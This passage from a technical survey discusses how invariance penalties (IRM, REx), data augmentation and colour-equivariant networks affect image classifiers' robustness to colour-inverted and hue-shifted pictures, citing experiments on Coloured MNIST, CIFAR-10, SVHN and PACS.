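ERM's training accuracy is slightly above the 85 per cent that any general rule could reach, probably because the network memorised some of the noisy labels. The greyscale model is a yardstick, since someone had to know that colour was the shortcut and remove it by hand. (The usual weighted conversion to greyscale would not do, because it leaves pure green brighter than pure red.)

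IRM came within about 6 percentage points of the greyscale model's accuracy, although its training did not specify which feature to ignore. Its predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially where the network was very confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images with such confident predictions to estimate the small differences between the domains.

The main result has held up in later tests. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, measured test-domain accuracy of 14.0 per cent for ERM, 65.6 per cent for IRM and 67.2 per cent for REx. But they tuned their models partly on accuracy in the test domain, which domain generalisation is supposed to do without. They report that they took this procedure from Arjovsky and colleagues.

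Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, also chose models by test-domain accuracy. They obtained 60.2 per cent for IRM, 56.3 for REx, 32.5 for group DRO, 30.0 for CORAL, 29.9 for ERM and 24.5 for DANN. This is the order we would expect from the calculation above. Another alignment method, which compares whole feature distributions with kernels, reached 50.7 per cent, but random guessing would do about as well.

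### From coloured digits to negatives

IRM's success on Coloured MNIST suggests an argument that methods of this kind should also make classifiers robust to negatives and hue shifts:

1. Inverting or hue-shifting images changes the domain.
2. IRM and related methods find predictors that are invariant across the training domains.
3. A predictor that is invariant across the training domains stays accurate in new ones.

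Each of the three is only partly true. If all three were fully true, a network trained with IRM on photographs, paintings and cartoons should recognise a horse in a colour-inverted image.

### Two kinds of domain change

Inverted images with unchanged labels do form a new domain, as the first section explained. But this domain differs from the training data in another way than the test domain of Coloured MNIST does. Ye and colleagues separate two kinds of shift. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit, with density p(z) in the training domain and q(z) in the test domain. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the domains, and T the set that occurs in both. Then

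diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has new feature values, and correlation shift measures how much the relation between familiar values and the label has changed. Both lie between 0 and 1. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses both terms, and describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space that the training data never covered.

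Ye and colleagues estimate correlation shift and diversity shift by training a network to tell the domains apart and applying the formulas to its features. They checked the method on versions of Coloured MNIST with one training domain. When the share of digits whose colour disagreed with the label rose from 10 per cent in training to 90 per cent in testing, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift 0.00. For colour alone, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8. When they kept the relation between red, green and the label the same but made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated correlation shift was 0.00 and the diversity shift 0.93.

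The diversity and correlation shifts between ordinary MNIST digits and their negatives can be worked out without an estimate. Background brightness is 0 in every training image and 1 in every negative. These values never overlap, so the diversity shift in background brightness is 1, the largest possible, and the correlation shift is 0.

In colour photographs, inversion and hue shifts can each mix correlation shift with diversity shift. CIFAR-10 contains both dark objects on light backgrounds and light objects on dark ones, so inversion produces some familiar patterns with the wrong class attached. Hue shifts do this more often. In a photograph of a deer on grass, a 120° shift turns the green grass blue. Blue backgrounds in CIFAR-10 usually go with ships and aeroplanes, so the change to the background is partly a correlation shift. The change to the deer is mostly a diversity shift, because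 the training set contains no deer in the shifted colours. The mixture depends on the angle of the hue shift and on the photographs.

The test domain in Coloured MNIST swaps the roles of red and green, both of which the network saw in training. A hue shift of 120° would turn red digits green, but it would also turn green digits blue, a colour absent from training. IRM's 66.9 per cent test accuracy is therefore evidence about the red digits turned green, but not about the green digits turned blue.

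### Whether the methods find what is invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds an invariance that extends to all domains when the relationships are linear and there are enough training domains. For an input of d numbers and a representation of rank r (roughly the number of independent features it keeps), their theorem requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different domains. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and ten features, that is more than 3,300 domains. They call the theorem pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

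In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many training domains IRM needs in a simpler model. Each image combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between domains. If the combination is linear, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features when there are more than d_e training domains. With d_e or fewer, it also uses environmental features, under mild conditions.

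An example with two domains and two environmental features, a and b, each with a variance of 1, shows why. In one training domain, a averages +3 for one class and −3 for the other, while b averages 0 for both. In the other domain, a averages 0 for both classes, while b averages +4 and −4. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but the combination 0.8a + 0.6b averages +2.4 and −2.4 in both domains, with a variance of 1, so the same classifier is best for it in both. IRM's constraint allows this combination, and using it lowers the loss. In a third domain where the averages of a have changed sign, the combination indicates the wrong class.

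Photographs surely have more than three environmental features, but a PACS experiment has only three training domains. The guarantees in the available proofs therefore don't extend to typical image collections. This comparison proves nothing about any particular neural network, because the linear model only crudely approximates one.

The practical version, IRMv1, has further problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that it can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems close to those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM in new domains. They trace this to the gap between full IRM, which allows any classifier w, and IRMv1, which only tests whether rescaling the scores would help. They also find IRM extremely fragile to sampling, so chance differences between finite datasets can disrupt it.

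A network can also satisfy the penalty by learning nothing. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty had an average loss of 0.69 in the training and test domains of two versions of Coloured MNIST. A classifier that always gives both classes a probability of 50 per cent has this loss, the natural logarithm of 2, and is perfectly invariant. More careful optimisation lowered IRMv1's test loss to 0.47 on one version but left it at 0.69 on the other.

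That paper's remedy is a new method, MRI, which reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for a given feature value to be the same in all domains, while MRI requires the average feature value for a given label to be the same. With the more careful optimisation, MRI's test losses were 0.64 and 0.29, close to the 0.58 and 0.24 of a model designed not to use colour. MRI improves substantially on IRMv1, but it still depends on colour having a different relation to the label in each training domain.

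### Changes that no training domain contains

Of the classifiers f and g from the first section, only f recognises negatives. If there are several training domains, none containing negatives, and f and g give the same scores to every picture in them, then f and g have the same loss in each domain. The average, maximum and variance of those losses are therefore also the same, as are the derivatives in IRMv1. If the features of f and g also agree on the training pictures, the alignment penalties are equal too, and no value of λ or β makes any of these objectives lower for f than for g.

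Polarity stays the same across training domains if they all have light strokes on a dark background. The relation between light strokes and the digit is then stable, so a method that removes whatever varies between domains need not remove a dependence on light strokes.

Most experiments on CIFAR-10 have only one training domain, so there are no other domains to compare it with. The variance of the loss across domains is 0, the worst-domain loss is the ordinary loss, and the alignment terms vanish. IRMv1 still penalises badly scaled scores, but a network that minimises the ordinary loss already scales them correctly.

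Adding a domain of negatives would let the penalties act on differences between polarities, but ERM hardly needs them, since Hosseini and colleagues' MNIST network handled both polarities after standard training on both. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general point that ERM is a sound way to seek invariance when some classifier has zero error in every domain, though it may need data from many domains. Such a classifier has equal losses everywhere, so a penalty has nothing to correct. These penalties are useful when a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the stable feature does, as the label noise ensures in Coloured MNIST. If a training set contains every image in both polarities, polarity carries no information about the class and so can't be such a shortcut.

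Generalisation is harder when the training set includes negatives of only some classes, because polarity then helps predict the label. Even so, in the held-out-class experiment, models trained with plain ERM sometimes recognised negatives of a class that had none in training.

PACS lies between these cases. Its cartoons and paintings use colour more freely than its photographs, so a penalty might reduce a network's dependence on hue. Its sketches are dark lines on white, and no domain consists of light lines on black, so a network can learn much less about polarity. The penalties made little difference even for the changes of style that PACS does contain. Ye and colleagues classify the dataset as mostly diversity shift, and IRM, REx, group DRO, CORAL and DANN all scored within 1.1 points of ERM on it.

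Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for non-linear networks. They construct a predictor that uses only the fixed features on images close to the training domains and all features elsewhere. On nearly all training images it matches the ideal invariant predictor. The share on which it differs is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε > 1 sets how wide a region counts as close. With 1,000 environmental features and ε = 1.5, this is less than one image in ten trillion. The IRMv1 penalty is correspondingly tiny, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. In a domain far from all the training domains, the same predictor behaves like ERM on almost every image. If the environmental features there have reversed their relation to the label, it can be wrong more than 95 per cent of the time. The proof extends to REx and similar penalties.

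The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost the same on the objective as the ideal one, but not that training would find it. On Coloured MNIST, training found a much better predictor. However, the test domain there uses the same two colours as training, and a colour-inverted digit is much further from the training images.

### Conditions under which invariance is enough

Defenders of invariance have mostly replied by stating when it works. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition that also covers non-linear models. They look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over a family of possible domains. Let h(x) be a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every domain of the family. The predictor based on h is optimal if, for every domain, the family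 also contains a modified version in which the rest of the image adds no information about the label beyond what h(x) provides.

Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. Someone could photograph the same dog in front of a green screen in a studio, recreating the wind and light so that the dog looks the same but the background gives no clue to the label. If the family of domains includes such studio pictures, a predictor based on the animal's appearance is optimal. If it contains only animals in their natural habitats, the background is always useful and ignoring it lowers accuracy. If it includes photographs taken in complete darkness, the relation between appearance and label no longer holds and no reasonable solution exists.

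This result shows that invariance can be the right aim in non-linear problems, but it takes the family as given. A set of ordinary photographs is not enough to determine whether photographic negatives belong to the family, and a different choice of family can make a different feature optimal. For irises or stained cells, a family that included every hue shift would rule out colour features that the task needs.

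Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps both the principle and its conditions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the claim that IRM recovers the causal features if the training domains are sufficiently diverse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, treats it as crucial that the shortcuts vary between training domains. Neither condition holds for polarity in ordinary photographs, so even if both claims are correct, they don't support any prediction about negatives.

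*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance on philosophical grounds. It links truth to what stays invariant across channels of information, and presents IRM as an application of that idea. Repeating in a language model's training text that Berlin is the capital of France, for example, would not make it true. The argument is a good reason to distrust mere frequency, but it needs channels that differ in the relevant respect. For colour inversion, photographs, paintings and cartoons mostly don't, because nearly all of them show the same parts of a scene as light.

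Other recent work changes how the penalty works. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* analyses a method that treats domains as random draws and minimises a high quantile of their losses, such as the loss that 95 per cent of domains stay below. As the quantile approaches 100 per cent, the method converges, under some assumptions, to the invariant-risk predictor with the lowest loss. This clearly defines robustness across domains like those in training, but a domain of colour-inverted images is an unlikely draw from a source that has produced only ordinary pictures. In a study of recommendation systems, *RMBRec* (2026) reports that REx tends to be more stable than penalties on gradients, but notes that it equalises only the losses and does not constrain the features directly.

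Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, describes the field as a search for assumptions weak enough to hold in real problems and strong enough to be useful. Arjovsky and colleagues present IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances from data, whereas practitioners usually impose known ones through the network's design or altered training images. Colour transformations are unusual because they allow a very strong assumption without this discovery step. The formulas for inversion and hue shifts are known exactly, so the invariance is also known when the labels survive the change.

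## Widening the training data with transformed images

Data augmentation puts a known invariance straight into the data, by adding transformed copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. Each transformation T supplies a further training domain, and training minimises the average loss over all of them,

(1/n) · Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)],

where the program draws T at random for each image and sometimes leaves the image unchanged.

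Training on transformed images is ERM on a larger training set. The new domains suit ERM better than paintings or cartoons would, because the program draws the transformation T independently of the label, so the classifier cannot use T as a shortcut. Augmentation can also remove a diversity shift. For example, once the MNIST training set includes negatives, a white background is no longer new at test time. Adding shifted and mirrored digits, which made accuracy on negatives worse, does not remove this shift because their backgrounds are still black.

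Training on the test transformation itself fits the definition of domain generalisation only loosely, because the learner is given the formula for making the test images, though not the images themselves. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) call this a trivial adaptation to the test in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Researchers who compare augmentation methods usually keep the test distortions out of training. Anyone who just needs a classifier that works on negatives can still train on both original and inverted images, as Hosseini and colleagues did.

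### When a single training domain is enough

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, prove that one training domain can be enough if the right transformations are known. They assume that a feature h(X) of the image determines the label, apart from noise:

Y = m(h(X), η).

Here m is a fixed rule, and η is noise that is independent of h(X) and has the same distribution in every domain. For a picture x of a horse, h(x) might be the animal's outline. Everything else about the images can vary between domains, including how often horses stand on grass. A causal invariant transformation is a T with h(T(x)) = h(x) for every image x, so it can change only features that don't affect the label.

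The aim is a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains that follow this model. If h were known, the best predictor based on h in a single domain would achieve it. Nobody can write down which function of the pixels gives a horse's outline, but it is easy to name changes that leave the outline alone. Wang and colleagues show that such changes can stand in for h. One minimises the ordinary loss in one domain, subject to

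f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in a chosen set.

The result is optimal in the worst case if the set is rich enough that some chain of its transformations can turn any image into any other image with the same h.

Repeating a one-degree hue shift produces every whole-degree shift, but a second inversion restores the original image, so inversion produces only one new image. If h is the outline of a horse, many images with different backgrounds and lighting share h, and inversion turns almost none of them into one another. In that case, the theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier that is invariant only to inversion.

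The argument works for negatives with a more modest choice of h, where h(x) records everything about a picture except whether it is a positive or a negative. Only a picture and its negative then share the same h, so inversion alone is a rich enough set of transformations, and the guarantee covers negatives of ordinary photographs. The constraint excludes the classifier from the first section that labels every negative "frog".

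The theorem concerns the exact minimum over all possible functions, not what a network learns from a finite dataset. It also assumes that h(T(x)) = h(x), which has to be known from outside the data. A half-turn in hue breaks that assumption for yellow and blue irises because it swaps their colours.

### Penalising different answers to the same picture

Adding copies to the training set encourages a network to classify both versions correctly, but it does not require the same output for both. Wang and colleagues turn their constraint into a penalty and minimise

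(1/n) · Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · max over T of D(f(xᵢ), f(T(xᵢ))) ],

where D measures the distance between two outputs and is 0 only if they are equal.

They tested this on a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST. In training, each class had two possible stroke colours and two possible background colours, while the test images had random colours. The transformed copy of each training image was the original black-and-white digit. All the methods trained on the same coloured and black-and-white images. The penalised network scored 96.9 per cent on the test images, compared with 13.3 per cent for ERM, 15.8 for IRM and 28.1 for DANN.

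ERM can fit such a training set by using colour for the coloured digits and shape for the others. The penalty prevents this because it compares the two versions of each digit. ERM would probably have done far better with randomly coloured copies, because colour would then have been an unreliable clue. The large gap therefore shows that pairing each image with its copy helps when the copies alone still allow a shortcut, not that augmentation is weak in general.

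On PACS, Wang and colleagues trained generative networks to translate pictures from one training style to another, and used the translations as transformed copies of the originals. Their method averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy, against 85.5 for ERM. ERM with the same translated pictures averaged 85.7, so nearly all of the gain depended on the penalty.

*DAIR* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) compares losses instead of outputs. If ℓ is the loss on an image and ℓ′ the loss on its copy, the penalty is

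(√ℓ − √ℓ′)².

With the usual loss, the difference between the two losses is 0 when the network gives the correct class the same probability on both versions, even if it spreads the remaining probability differently. Comparing losses also works when T changes the correct label in a known way. For example, an image of a ripe tomato shifted to green could be labelled "unripe" in the training set, whereas a penalty on differing outputs would push the network to give the same answer for both images.

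### Random colours and random textures

Colour jitter, the most common colour augmentation, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of each training image, and often its hue. Hue and saturation changes have no effect on grey images such as MNIST digits. Brightness and contrast changes keep the light strokes lighter than the background, so no amount of jitter turns such an image into its negative.

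Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, use a much broader family of changes. For each training image the program

1. picks a filter size k, for example 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels;
2. draws the weights of a convolution with three input and three output channels from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²);
3. applies the convolution and uses the three output channels as a new colour image.

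A large filter scrambles textures smaller than itself and roughly preserves larger shapes. A single-pixel filter preserves every shape and changes only the colours. Each new channel is then a random weighted sum of the old red, green and blue values. Pixel values here are standardised to a mean of about 0, so a weight can be negative and turn light into dark.

A random convolution changes a grey pixel with standardised value p to (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)p in each output channel, with the three weights drawn independently for each channel. Each sum is negative half the time, so in one draw out of eight all three are negative and light and dark swap across the whole image. Random convolutions therefore sometimes produce something close to a negative, although Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy on negatives separately.

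In their most relevant test, they trained a small CNN on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections of digits. Average accuracy was 53.5 per cent with standard training and 57.0 per cent with colour jitter. Single-pixel filters, which change only colour, raised it to 69.2 per cent even when applied to only a tenth of the training images. The filters can swap light and dark, which probably explains part of the difference, since one of the four collections, Street View House Numbers (SVHN), has digits both lighter and darker than their background.

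The full method also blends the filtered image with the original in random proportions and penalises differences between the network's outputs for three such versions. The first two columns of results below are for networks trained on MNIST. MNIST-M places MNIST digits on random background pictures. The last two columns are for an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth.

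| Training images | MNIST-M | SVHN | PACS, photos | PACS, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.9% | 33.4% | 86.8% | 55.3% |
| Greyscale | 58.4% | 36.1% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Colour jitter | 62.7% | 39.6% | 84.6% | 62.4% |
| Random convolutions with penalty | 87.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% | 72.0% |

Style randomisation repaints photographs in the styles of different paintings, which replaces their textures and much of their colour. It requires a collection of paintings and a separate network to do the repainting. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 10.3 to 17.6 per cent, about as much as random convolutions did. However, Mertens and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures was less stable under hue shifts than the ordinary one, though the two models probably also differed in training recipe.

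### Searching for the transformations a model handles worst

Random augmentation mostly produces changes that the network already handles. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, instead search for the changes that most reduce the network's accuracy and add those to training.

Their set contains ten basic operations, among them changes of brightness and contrast, conversion to greyscale and strengthening of a single colour channel. Most have 20 or 30 strengths, which makes 211 options. A chain of three operations can thus take about 9.4 million forms. The search looks for the chain T with the lowest accuracy over a whole set of images:

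min over T of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

Hosseini and Poovendran searched for a separate colour shift for each picture. Here one chain of transformations applies to every picture, so for the same set of transformations this minimum accuracy cannot be lower than the worst-case accuracy defined earlier.

Volpi and Murino searched for chains of image operations that lower accuracy, using either random draws or a simple evolutionary search. The evolutionary search starts with ten random chains, favours those that lower accuracy most, swaps parts between them and occasionally replaces an operation. After 1,000 trials it had reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 12.2 per cent on average, while 10,000 random draws reduced it to 16.0 per cent.

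Training alternates between updating the network and searching for chains of image transformations that reduce its accuracy. At first the list of transformations contains only "no change". The network trains for 10,000 steps, with a transformation drawn from the list for each image. A search on 1,000 training images then finds a damaging chain and adds it to the list. The MNIST experiment repeats this cycle 100 times.

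| Test | Standard training | Random chains | Chains from random search | Chains from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, negatives | 43.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, hue and saturation attack | 97.9% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, worst chain found | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
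| CIFAR-10, worst chain found | 56.5% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |

Accuracy on negatives more than doubled, but random chains of operations did just as well as searched ones. Negatives were probably not very new to these networks, because one of the ten operations, solarising, inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold. If an earlier step lightens the black background to dark grey, solarising with a low threshold inverts both the background and the strokes, producing something close to a negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a broad set of colour operations can cover inversion without including it explicitly, but weak evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar change.

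The hue and saturation row hardly changes because MNIST digits are grey, so the attack can at most tint the strokes.

The evolutionary search improved accuracy on harder tests. Accuracy on SVHN was 36.5 per cent with standard training, 39.5 with random chains and 48.9 with chains from the search. For CIFAR-10, Volpi and Murino left out solarising and greyscale and used chains of five operations. The evolutionary search gave the best result on the worst chain, without lowering accuracy on the original images. They did not report a test on CIFAR-10 negatives.

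The formula does not prevent the search from finding a chain of transformations that destroys the object. Volpi and Murino rely on mild operations and short chains to keep the labels valid, and leave an explicit constraint to future work. When they searched for chains that make a face detector fail, its accuracy fell from 87.8 to 17.4 per cent. However, the detector tended to fail when parts of the face, such as the nose, were no longer visible, so some of those failures are weak evidence of a flaw in the detector.

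### Learning the transformation from examples

Some changes, such as from day to night, have no simple formula. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Alexander Robey first trains a generative network G(x, δ) on images from two domains. The network converts an image x from one domain to the style of the other, and different values of δ give different versions. He then trains the classifier on labelled images from the first domain and the versions of them that G generates.

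The thesis compares three ways of choosing δ. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws random values and trains on the version with the highest loss. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws random values and trains on all the resulting versions. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) adjusts δ step by step to increase the loss.

The test most relevant to colour change uses SVHN. The first domain contains ordinary pictures of house numbers, and the second contains the same kind of pictures with an inverted HSV colour spectrum. The table shows results for this test and three others, with one version of each method. The second column of results is for training against small pixel perturbations.

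| Change from training to test | Standard training | Small perturbations | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, inverted HSV spectrum | 67.8% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 35.2% | 32.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 40.7% |
| SVHN, brightness | 33.3% | 30.6% | 68.2% | 63.2% | 19.3% |
| MNIST, blue to red background | 84.4% | 82.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 91.8% |

On the inverted spectrum, MRT did slightly better than the two baselines, while MDA and MAT did worse. Robey explains that SVHN already contains a wide range of hues, so standard training works fairly well and a learned model of hue adds little. This agrees with Hosseini and colleagues' findings on colour variety within a class. Robey also attributes MRT's lead to its search for difficult versions of each image. That is less convincing, because a variant that apparently drew only one version per image,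 which left nothing to search through, scored the same 72.0 per cent as one that drew ten.

The generative network, G, learns from training images of the test domain, although the classifier never sees their labels. Most of these results are therefore closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. In one experiment that avoids this problem, Robey gave the MNIST digits 0 to 4 blue backgrounds and 5 to 9 red ones, and trained both G and the classifier only on these images. When all the test digits had red backgrounds, standard training scored 50.7 per cent and MRT scored 96.2 per cent. G had learned to recolour backgrounds regardless of the digit, which broke the link between colour and class.

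A learned transformation can also be wrong. When the task was to remove random rectangles from images, G never learned to remove any. With the removal programmed by hand, MRT raised accuracy from 50.3 to 65.3 per cent, while on a similar task a learned transformation raised it from 57.0 to 62.0 per cent. Robey concludes that a known model is often the better choice when one is available. Inversion and hue shifts have known models, so a generative network only adds a source of error.

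### Whether training on one distortion helps with another

The main objection to augmentation is that it may teach a network the particular changes in its training set and little else. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on images with a single kind of distortion. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on, but did very badly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise sets random pixels to black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. People see little difference between the two, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

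Mintun and colleagues offer a more precise account, in which transfer depends on how similar the training and test transformations are to a network. They take a network with standard training and record how a transformation t shifts the features φ in its last hidden layer, on average over a sample of images:

v(t) = E[φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].

The distance between an augmentation method and a test distortion is then

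min over a of ‖v(a) − v̄‖,

where a runs over many transformations drawn from the augmentation method and v̄ is the average of v over versions of the distortion. The minimum matters here. A broad method counts as close to a distortion if it occasionally produces something similar, even if most of its output looks quite different.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and tested it on 15 distortions. For 12 of these, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Networks trained on geometric operations also did better on motion blur, which resembles a superposition of shifted copies, while colour operations gave no benefit. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness, one of the exceptions. They suggest that their features may represent brightness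 badly because it is a single simple quantity that varies a great deal between images. This limits how far their account applies to value shifts.

To test whether well-known methods did well only because their augmentations resembled the distortions in the standard test, they made 30 new distortions and kept the ten least like those in the test. They adjusted the strengths so that a network trained with standard augmentation made about as many errors on the new set as on the standard one.

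| Augmentation | Error on the standard distortions | Error on the dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Style randomisation | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of randomly altered versions) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

These are error rates on ImageNet pictures. DeepAugment makes its changes inside an image-processing network. Every special augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new distortions, and Patch Gaussian, the narrowest, lost nearly all of it. Several robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new distortions were not simply harder.

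If this account is right, Volpi and Murino's networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on negatives because solarising can produce near-negatives, and colour jitter alone should do little to improve accuracy on inverted images. Both predictions fit the results, though nobody measured the distance between colour jitter and a negative in these experiments. A result involving polarity fits the account less well. One of the new distortions scattered dark pixels over the picture, and the measure placed it far from a standard distortion that scatters bright pixels, yet all the augmentation methods considerably lowered the error on the dark-pixel distortion. Mintun and colleagues treat this as a possible failure of their measure.

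Geirhos and colleagues' noise result may be consistent with the similarity account, since the two kinds of noise look alike to people, while Mintun and colleagues measure similarity in a network's features. But because that measure requires a trained network, it is harder to use to predict whether an augmentation will help with a change that nobody has tried.

The best reply to the objection is to vary the augmentation. Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, and error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They also found that adding many dissimilar operations raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. A broad method can therefore include many rare changes with little increase in error, and is more likely to include one that resembles the next test. AugMix and DeepAugment both still outperformed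 standard augmentation on the dissimilar distortions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corrupted images.

The objection is weaker than it first appears for inversion and hue shifts, because one can add the exact transformation to the training data. It does give reason to doubt that this will also protect a classifier from fog, blur or a change of drawing style.

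### The cost where colour is informative

Augmentation does not always lower accuracy on ordinary images. Volpi and Murino's networks lost no measurable accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16, trained with full-range hue and saturation shifts, lost 3.7 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

In the PACS experiments by Xu and colleagues, much of the drop in accuracy on photographs came from penalising the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same image. With random convolutions alone, the network scored 86.6 per cent on photographs and 69.7 on sketches. Adding the penalty raised the score on sketches to 72.0 but lowered it on photographs to 81.8. Without the penalty, the network could still use colour and texture in pictures that looked ordinary. Xu and colleagues warn that invariance to local texture, in which they include colour, may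 reduce accuracy on fine-grained tasks in a fixed domain.

When a hue shift swaps the colours of two classes that differ only in hue, no share of shifted training images lets a classifier label both the original and the shifted images correctly. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of yellow and blue irises that are identical except for hue, and a half-turn of the hue wheel gives each the colour of the other. The program applies the half-turn to a share q of the training images and keeps their labels. Among the training images that look blue, a share 1 − q then show blue irises and a share q show recoloured yellow ones. If q is 10 per cent, the best answer for a blue-looking flower is still "blue iris", with 90 per cent confidence, so the classifier gets every ordinary flower right and every recoloured one wrong. If q is 50 per cent, hue no longer distinguishes the species and the classifier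 can only guess.

If outline or markings also distinguished the two species, the same augmentation would encourage the network to use them, and a larger q could help it classify both correctly. When only hue distinguishes the classes, the remedy is to limit the shifts to a range that does not turn one class into another.

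## Building colour symmetry into the network

Augmentation trains a network to classify a picture and its recoloured copy alike, but a search like Hosseini and Poovendran's can still find colour shifts that make the trained network misclassify a picture. A designer can instead build the network so that a colour change has a known effect on its features, whatever weights it learns. The network then needs no recoloured training pictures, but the designer must know beforehand which colour change to expect.

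### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose two photographs show identically shaped tulips, one red and one blue, on a grey background. An invariant network computes the same features for both, so no later step can tell them apart. An equivariant network computes features that represent both shape and colour, so it can recognise the shared shape and still distinguish the red tulip from the blue one.

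Let T_g be a colour change with setting g, and let Φ be the function that computes the features. Then for every picture x and every g,

invariance: Φ(T_g x) = Φ(x);

equivariance: Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x),

where T′_g is a fixed, known change to the features, such as a reordering. Invariance is the special case in which T′_g changes nothing. Ordinary convolutions are already equivariant to position, since moving a horse ten pixels to the left moves its features to the left as well.

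The simplest approximation to colour invariance is greyscale input, although a hue shift in HSV can still change a pixel's greyscale brightness. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, trained ResNets on colour and greyscale versions of six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of car models and pet breeds. On ordinary test images, the greyscale networks scored within 1.2 points of the colour ones. A network trained without colour can therefore do these tasks nearly as well, but this would not hold for tasks where the answer depends on colour.

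### Colour-equivariant convolutions

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, adapted a method that others had developed for rotated pictures. They treat each pixel as a point in a space whose three axes are red, green and blue. The greys lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1). Rotating the space about this diagonal leaves every grey where it is and changes the hue of all other colours. For an angle θ, let a = (1 − cos θ)/3 and b = sin θ/√3. The new values are

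R* = (cos θ + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B,

G* = (a + b)R + (cos θ + a)G + (a − b)B,

B* = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (cos θ + a)B.

At 120°, cos θ is −½ and both a and b are ½, so every coefficient is 0 or 1. The rotation then only permutes the channels, giving R* = B, G* = R and B* = G. Red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red.

The network uses this rotation as follows, here with three hues 120° apart:

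1. The first layer learns a filter with three weights at each position, one per colour channel. It makes two more copies by rotating those weights by 120° and 240°, and applies all three copies to the picture.
2. Each feature therefore has three slots, one for each copy. Later layers also learn one set of weights and reuse it for all three slots, with the order of their inputs moved round in step.
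3. After the last of these layers, the network keeps only the largest of the three values in each feature. This step is called pooling.

For example, a filter one pixel wide with the weights (1, 0, 0) has the copies (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A pure red petal produces the responses 1, 0, 0, and a pure blue one produces 0, 0, 1. Only the order of the responses differs, so the largest is 1 in both cases.

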